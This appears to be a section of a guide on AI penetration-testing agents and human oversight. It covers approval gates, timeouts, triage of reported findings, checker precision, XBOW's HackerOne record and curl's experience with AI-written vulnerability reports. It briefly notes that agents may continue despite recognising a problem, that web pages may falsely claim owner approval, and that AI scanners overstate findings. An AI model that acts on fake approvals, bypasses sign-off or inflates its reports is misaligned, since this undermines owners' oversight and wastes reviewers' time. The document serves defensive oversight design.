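The easiest way to choose the important decisions would be to let the agent ask whenever it is unsure. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. APTS requires "Confidence-Based Escalation (Scope Uncertainty)" at Tier 1.

But an agent that has misread a response may not be uncertain about it. If it has recorded the password as belonging to the test copy, the login looks routine and gives it no reason to ask. A web page could also falsely state that the owner has already approved the login. And a model may recognise the problem and continue anyway, as Anthropic's research model usually did in the reruns.

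The mediator should therefore request important human decisions based on facts it can observe, such as a login with an unfamiliar password, a new destination or an attempt to change data. Such rules can also miss things, because a found credential may be a login token inside a web address that no rule matches. The agent's own questions can help fill those gaps, provided that the agent can add requests for approval but not cancel them.

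### When nobody answers

A test's most important decision may come up overnight, when a reviewer may not be available. AWS warns that an agent can stall indefinitely if there is no time limit or other person to ask. APTS-HO-003, "Decision Timeout and Default-Safe Behavior", is mandatory at Tier 1. OWASP's guide suggests approval windows of 15 minutes for medium-impact actions and 30 minutes for high-impact ones, while critical actions need someone to confirm them live.

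The safe default for the found password is to refuse the login when the 30 minutes run out and list the password in the report as found but not tried. While it waits, the agent can continue with work that does not depend on the login. If it waited idly, 16 unanswered medium-impact requests in a row would use up the site's four-hour test window.

A late approval can also be risky. If the operator approves after 29 minutes, the account may have had four failed logins in the meantime, and one more would lock it. The mediator should check the conditions again before it allows the action.

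Refusing a request is sometimes unsafe. For example, if the agent has uploaded a test file and is waiting for permission to delete it, a refusal leaves the file on the site. The owner can avoid this by approving the upload and the deletion together.

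## Human review of the reported findings

When a test of the invoice site ends, the agent leaves a list of candidate findings. Someone has to check which are real before the firm pays a developer to fix them or warns customers about their data.

### Reviewing one candidate

Suppose the agent reports that customer A can open invoice 1042, which belongs to customer B. A reviewer could check the report like this.

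1. **Confirm the scope.** The reviewer compares the address and both accounts with the owner's list before sending anything. If the finding lies outside the scope, reproducing it would be a second unauthorised access, so the reviewer stops and informs the owner.
2. **Reproduce it from a clean state.** The firm restores the test copy to its original data. The reviewer opens a fresh browser, logs in as A and requests invoice 1042. Without the reset, the invoice might open only because the agent had earlier logged in as B or changed the invoice's owner.
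3. **Run controls.** Invoice 9999 does not exist, so requesting it should fail. If it also shows B's name, the site may be returning the same sample page for every number. A's own invoice, 1041, should open, which shows that the login works. The reviewer also requests 1042 without logging in. If that succeeds, the weakness is worse than the agent reported.
4. **Judge the severity in context.** The reviewer asks who could use the weakness on the live site and what they would gain.
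5. **Merge duplicates.** The agent may have reported the same missing check for the invoice page, its printable version and the phone app. If one repair fixes all three, they are one finding. The reviewer keeps all three addresses and retries each after the repair.
6. **Record the verdict.** The finding is confirmed, rejected or undetermined, and the record includes the evidence and the reason.

Steps 2 and 3 require one login and four page loads, which is about five requests if the tool fetches only the page itself. The 50 requests set aside for reproduction in the invoice budget would cover ten candidates.

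Rating severity usually takes the most judgement. In *Category Archives*, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the free data-transfer software curl, describes a flaw in curl that an Anthropic employee found with the company's scanner for open-source code. A malicious server could use the flaw to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. However, the upload had to be about the right size, the attacker needed a pattern of memory use that differs between systems, and the most likely result of an attack was a crash. curl's team rated the flaw HIGH instead of CRITICAL.

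Merging duplicate findings is hard to automate. Noumi and colleagues list it among the problems they could not fully solve, because agents tend to invent a new identifier when they find the same weakness again in a later phase. Comparing text fingerprints helps, but two descriptions of the same weakness can differ in every sentence.

Larger organisations divide these steps among several people. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff at the reporting platform HackerOne sort the reports first. A GitLab engineer then validates each report, calculates its severity score and tracks it until the company has fixed the problem.

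### Undetermined results

A reviewer may fail to reproduce a finding because a login expired, a firewall blocked the request or the site was down. None of these shows that the site is safe. The altered responses in *ATOBench* also made successful probes look like failures.

Noumi and colleagues found this mistake in PyRIT, a tool for testing AI models. When PyRIT could not evaluate an attack, it recorded the attack as a failure. They argue that these attacks are more likely than others to have succeeded, since a model's provider may block a response because the attack was working.

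Suppose 1,000 attempts include 50 real successes, and the tool cannot evaluate 40% of the successes and 4% of the failures. The undetermined group contains 20 real successes and 38 failures. Real successes make up about a third of that group, compared with 5% of all attempts. Counting the whole group as safe would miss 20 of the 50 successes.

The paper's procedure gives a separate verdict, "unscoreable", when an attempt ends in an error, when the budget for a second check has run out, or when rewording the judging model's instructions changes its answer. A human reviewer can use the same verdict and write down what is missing, such as "test account locked; repeat with a new one".

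Undetermined results belong in the coverage disclosure that OWASP's standard requires, because the owner cannot treat those areas as tested.

### Calculating precision

Precision is the share of reported findings that are real. It depends on the quality of the check, but also on how common real weaknesses are. Let p be the share of attempts that are real successes, d the share of those that the check detects, and f the share of the others that it flags by mistake. The check then correctly flags p · d of all attempts and wrongly flags (1 − p) · f, so:

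Precision = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

This is Bayes' rule, which Noumi and colleagues apply to tests in which an agent tries to make an AI model break its rules and a program judges whether the agent succeeded. For illustration, they assume that 5% of attempts succeed, that the program detects 90% of the successes, and that it wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes.

Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the program flags 45 of them. It also flags 285 of the 950 failures. Only 45 of the 330 flagged attempts succeeded, so the program's precision is about 14%. At 20 minutes per flagged attempt, a reviewer would need 110 hours to check them all.

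If a second check examines only the 330 candidates, passes 85% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, and makes errors independent of the first program's, about 38 real and 29 false candidates remain. Precision rises to 57%, and reviewing these 67 candidates takes about 22 hours.

Odds show why the second check helps so much. Before any check, the odds that an attempt succeeded are 1 to 19. A flag from the first program multiplies them by d/f, which is 0.9/0.3, or 3, and a pass from the second multiplies them by 0.85/0.1, or 8.5. The odds are then 25.5 to 19, a probability of 57%.

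The same formula shows that a vendor's precision figure depends on how often attempts succeed on the test site. On a practice site where half of all attempts succeed, the first program alone would have a precision of 75%. Its precision would be 3% on a well-defended site where 1% succeed. A buyer should ask what kind of site the vendor used.

### When the second check repeats the first one's mistakes

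Multiplying the odds is valid only if the two checks make independent errors. A model that has mistaken a refusal page for an invoice may well make the same mistake when a new prompt asks it to check. Suppose the second check simply repeats the first verdict in 60% of cases and judges independently in the rest:

| Check | Real candidates | False candidates | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
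| First program only | 45 | 285 | 14% | 110 hours |
| Independent second check | 38 | 29 | 57% | 22 hours |
| Second check that repeats 60% of verdicts | 42 | 182 | 19% | 75 hours |

If the second check repeated every verdict, the reviewer would still have 330 candidates, and the owner would have paid for a check that ruled nothing out. Noumi and colleagues recommend a second check that uses another provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. For the invoice site, ordinary software could search the response for B's invented name.

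The paper's platform has not reached this standard. Its second check is still a simple scorer instead of a model from another family, and the paper does not report its measured precision.

Even an independent second check dismisses about seven of the 45 real candidates that the first program found. It saves about 13 hours of review for each real candidate it dismisses, so whether the loss is acceptable depends on what a missed weakness could do. Instead of discarding the 263 dismissed candidates, the operator can move them to the end of the queue and review a sample. Roughly one in 39 would be real.

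### XBOW's submissions

HackerOne runs a platform on which companies invite outsiders to report weaknesses, often for a payment called a bounty. XBOW, a company that sells an autonomous testing agent, used its agent there and published the outcomes. According to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*, the agent produced nearly 1,060 submissions and reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking. The categories it lists add up to 1,044:

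| Outcome | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the company concerned | 130 |
| Triaged, mostly acknowledged without a fix | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

XBOW also states that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue. This contradicts its own figures, which list 245 submissions as informative or not applicable. XBOW explains that many of the informative submissions fell under a program's exclusions, such as weaknesses in other companies' software, and that its own team closed most of the 36 that were not applicable.

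Companies resolved or triaged 433 (49%) of the 886 submissions that had a decision. The share rises to 72% if every duplicate was a real weakness that somebody else had reported first. The 72% figure is a better measure of how often the agent's claims were true, while 49% better reflects how much new information the companies received.

Neither figure measures what the agent can do without people, because XBOW's security team reviewed the findings before submission to comply with HackerOne's policy. XBOW does not say how many findings its staff held back, so readers cannot calculate the precision of the agent's original list. Waisman (2025) reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that by August 2025 the agent led the global ranking and the company was turning its attention to paying customers.

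### HackerOne's rule on human validation

HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* prohibits agents, which it calls hackbots, from operating fully autonomously. Human experts must investigate, validate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submission. The operator must also follow each program's limits on automation and request volume.

HackerOne closes reports that nobody can reproduce or that lack a demonstration. Someone who submits unverified reports on a large scale gets a final warning for the first offence, a 12-month ban for the second and a permanent ban for the third. Repeatedly exaggerating severity also breaks its rules.

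The company once presented the requirement as provisional. In *Welcome, Hackbots*, Prins wrote that hackbots must not be fully autonomous "yet", a word the current rule leaves out. GitHub puts less emphasis on who does the checking. Its *Raising the bar* requires researchers to validate any tool's output before submitting it and to include a working demonstration of real impact.

### curl's experience with AI-written reports

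curl runs in over twenty billion installations, but a small group of maintainers handles its vulnerability reports. Most of those reports were wrong even before AI tools became common. Stenberg (2024), in *curl bug-bounty stats*, counted 477 since 2019, of which 15.4% were vulnerabilities, 19.4% were ordinary bugs and 65.3% were neither.

Then the number of poor reports grew. In one week of December 2025, curl received twelve submissions through HackerOne and confirmed none, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. Stenberg felt that he had done nothing but handle security reports that week. Some good reports arrived by other routes, including email.

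LWN, a free-software news site, reports that Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat but did not end the problem. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the program would close on 31 January.

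curl went back to HackerOne for its reports in March. By April the junk had gone, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to 15% or 16%, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*. Almost every report now involved AI. The end of the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but AI tools also improved in the same months, so curl's experience cannot show how much each change contributed.

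The review workload did not fall as the reports improved. In May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The number of real vulnerabilities also rose. In April he had expected curl to publish close to 50 in 2026, and by November the project had confirmed 81.

In two scans with Anthropic's technology, people reviewed lists of vulnerabilities the AI had found. Both scans examined source code, whereas a testing agent probes a running system.

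| Reports to curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos scan, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report labelled all five findings "confirmed". Stenberg (2026) recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that curl's security team spent a number of hours on them and kept one, which it rated low severity. The scan had already rechecked every candidate against the source code, but that check could not settle three of the cases, in which curl behaved as its documentation said it would.

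The November scan came from the service that had found the serious upload flaw. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg says its reports are high quality but label bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Its precision was 11% for vulnerabilities, but 91% of the 45 reports identified a real problem of some kind. An owner comparing tools needs to know which of these figures a vendor is quoting. One report was dangerously wrong because its suggested fix would have created the weakness it described.

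The 11% understates the scanner's performance for two other reasons. curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. It had also fixed 200 to 300 bugs that earlier AI tools helped find, which left fewer for later scans. When real weaknesses are rarer, an equally good tool has lower precision. In June, a week's work by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably with OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues of varying severity. By the date of Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, curl was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

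All these validation figures come from one unusually well-tested project. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same general trend, but he called his poll unscientific. On a small firm's invoice site that nobody has tested before, a higher share of the reported weaknesses would probably be real.

### Automatic proof or a person

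HackerOne requires a person to confirm each finding. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who works on XBOW, trusts ordinary software to prove findings. He told an audience that he had given them "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

His method works well for cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. XBOW's software opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the script ran, so the result does not depend on how persuasive the agent's report is. But some of XBOW's other automatic checks use a language model, which can make the same mistakes as the agent.

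Both companies have money at stake. XBOW advertises an agent that needs no human input, so compulsory review would make its product slower and more expensive to use. HackerOne's business depends on a community of human researchers. The article in which Prins argued that human judgement remains crucial also recommends bounty programs as one of the best ways to benefit from AI.

curl's maintainers sell neither product, although they do sell support and received both scans from Anthropic. They also have a reason to reject borderline reports, because each vulnerability means an official record, an advisory and more work. Stenberg openly connects the stricter threshold to that workload. A human verdict can therefore reflect the reviewer's interests as well as the evidence.

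The practical disagreement is only about whether a person must still review a finding after a program has reproduced its effect. HackerOne also requires a reproducible demonstration, and XBOW's staff did review its findings.

A sound automatic proof shows that an effect occurred, but the effect may not be a vulnerability. On the invoice site, a program can log in as A, request invoice 1042 and find B's name in the response. But B may have appointed A as its accountant and given A access to its invoices, in which case the site is working as intended. The OSS Scanner's 45 reports came with programs for reproducing the problems, but the curl project judged that only five described vulnerabilities.

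Judging business impact also requires information from outside the test. The automatic proof would be identical for two sites that expose invoices in the same way, even if one firm's invoices contain only order numbers and the other's contain patients' treatments.

A proof also doesn't show what the agent missed. If the agent never tried the password reset page, it has no finding there to prove or reject. A reviewer who reads the coverage list may notice the gap, though people overlook weaknesses too. A proof can also miss a real weakness. For example, an automated browser that waits five seconds would reject a script that runs after ten. Noumi and colleagues add that a checker cannot judge an attack that requires more ability than the checker has.

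The argument for dropping human review of individual findings is strongest where the owner can state in advance that an effect is never acceptable. For example, software can apply the rule "No customer account may open an invoice belonging to an unconnected account" to thousands of pages more consistently than a tired reviewer can. For other findings, software should first try to prove the effect, and a person should then judge whether it was intended and what its impact is. If proving it would be unsafe, for example because it would mean deleting live invoices, the reviewer can test on a copy or record the finding as undetermined.

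### Reviewer error

Suppose the 67 candidates from the independent second check go to a reviewer who judges 95% of real and 95% of false candidates correctly. The reviewer confirms about 36 real findings and one or two false ones, so the final list has a precision of about 96%. It still omits about 14 of the 50 real successes among the 1,000 attempts. The first program missed five, the second check dropped seven and the reviewer rejected two.

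Wrong rejections are harder to discover than wrong confirmations. A developer who starts a repair may notice that nothing is broken, but a rejected finding usually gets no further attention. A second person should therefore look at rejected findings that would be serious if real. The operator can also add a few known weaknesses to the queue unannounced and count how many the reviewer rejects.

Experienced reviewers change their minds too. In April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for curl's next release, then decided it was just a bug, as he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. The curl project now labels its assessments publicly and will reconsider one if somebody presents a convincing argument. Testing firms can let clients challenge verdicts in the same way, but this works only if the record includes the evidence behind each verdict.

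### Too many candidates for the reviewers

A reviewer with eight hours a week can check 24 candidate findings at 20 minutes each. If agents produce 30 a week, the backlog grows by six every week and reaches 312 after a year. The reviewer then has to rush or leave some candidates unread, so the request budget should account for review capacity.

curl reached this point in 2026. Its maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, considered the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users but acknowledged that it was too early to tell. The serious upload flaw arrived on 15 September, and the team confirmed it within hours. A similar report in July would have met a notice asking the sender to come back in August.

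On 26 October, curl began asking researchers to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that more people could help assess and fix them. More serious reports stay private. Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the weaknesses. A firm testing its own invoice site has no volunteers to help in this way and would gain little from publishing its weaknesses before fixing them.

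The report itself can save reviewers time. Stenberg asks for reports that open with a short paragraph written by a person and include a self-contained program that triggers the problem. The report on the upload flaw included a complete environment for reproducing it. If material like that cut the average check from 20 minutes to ten, the 67 candidates would take about 11 hours to check instead of 22.

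The reviewer should start with the candidate findings that could do the most damage, in case time runs out. Any that remain unread go into the report as "not reviewed", a form of "undetermined", and the operator should not send the agent to look for more until someone has read them.
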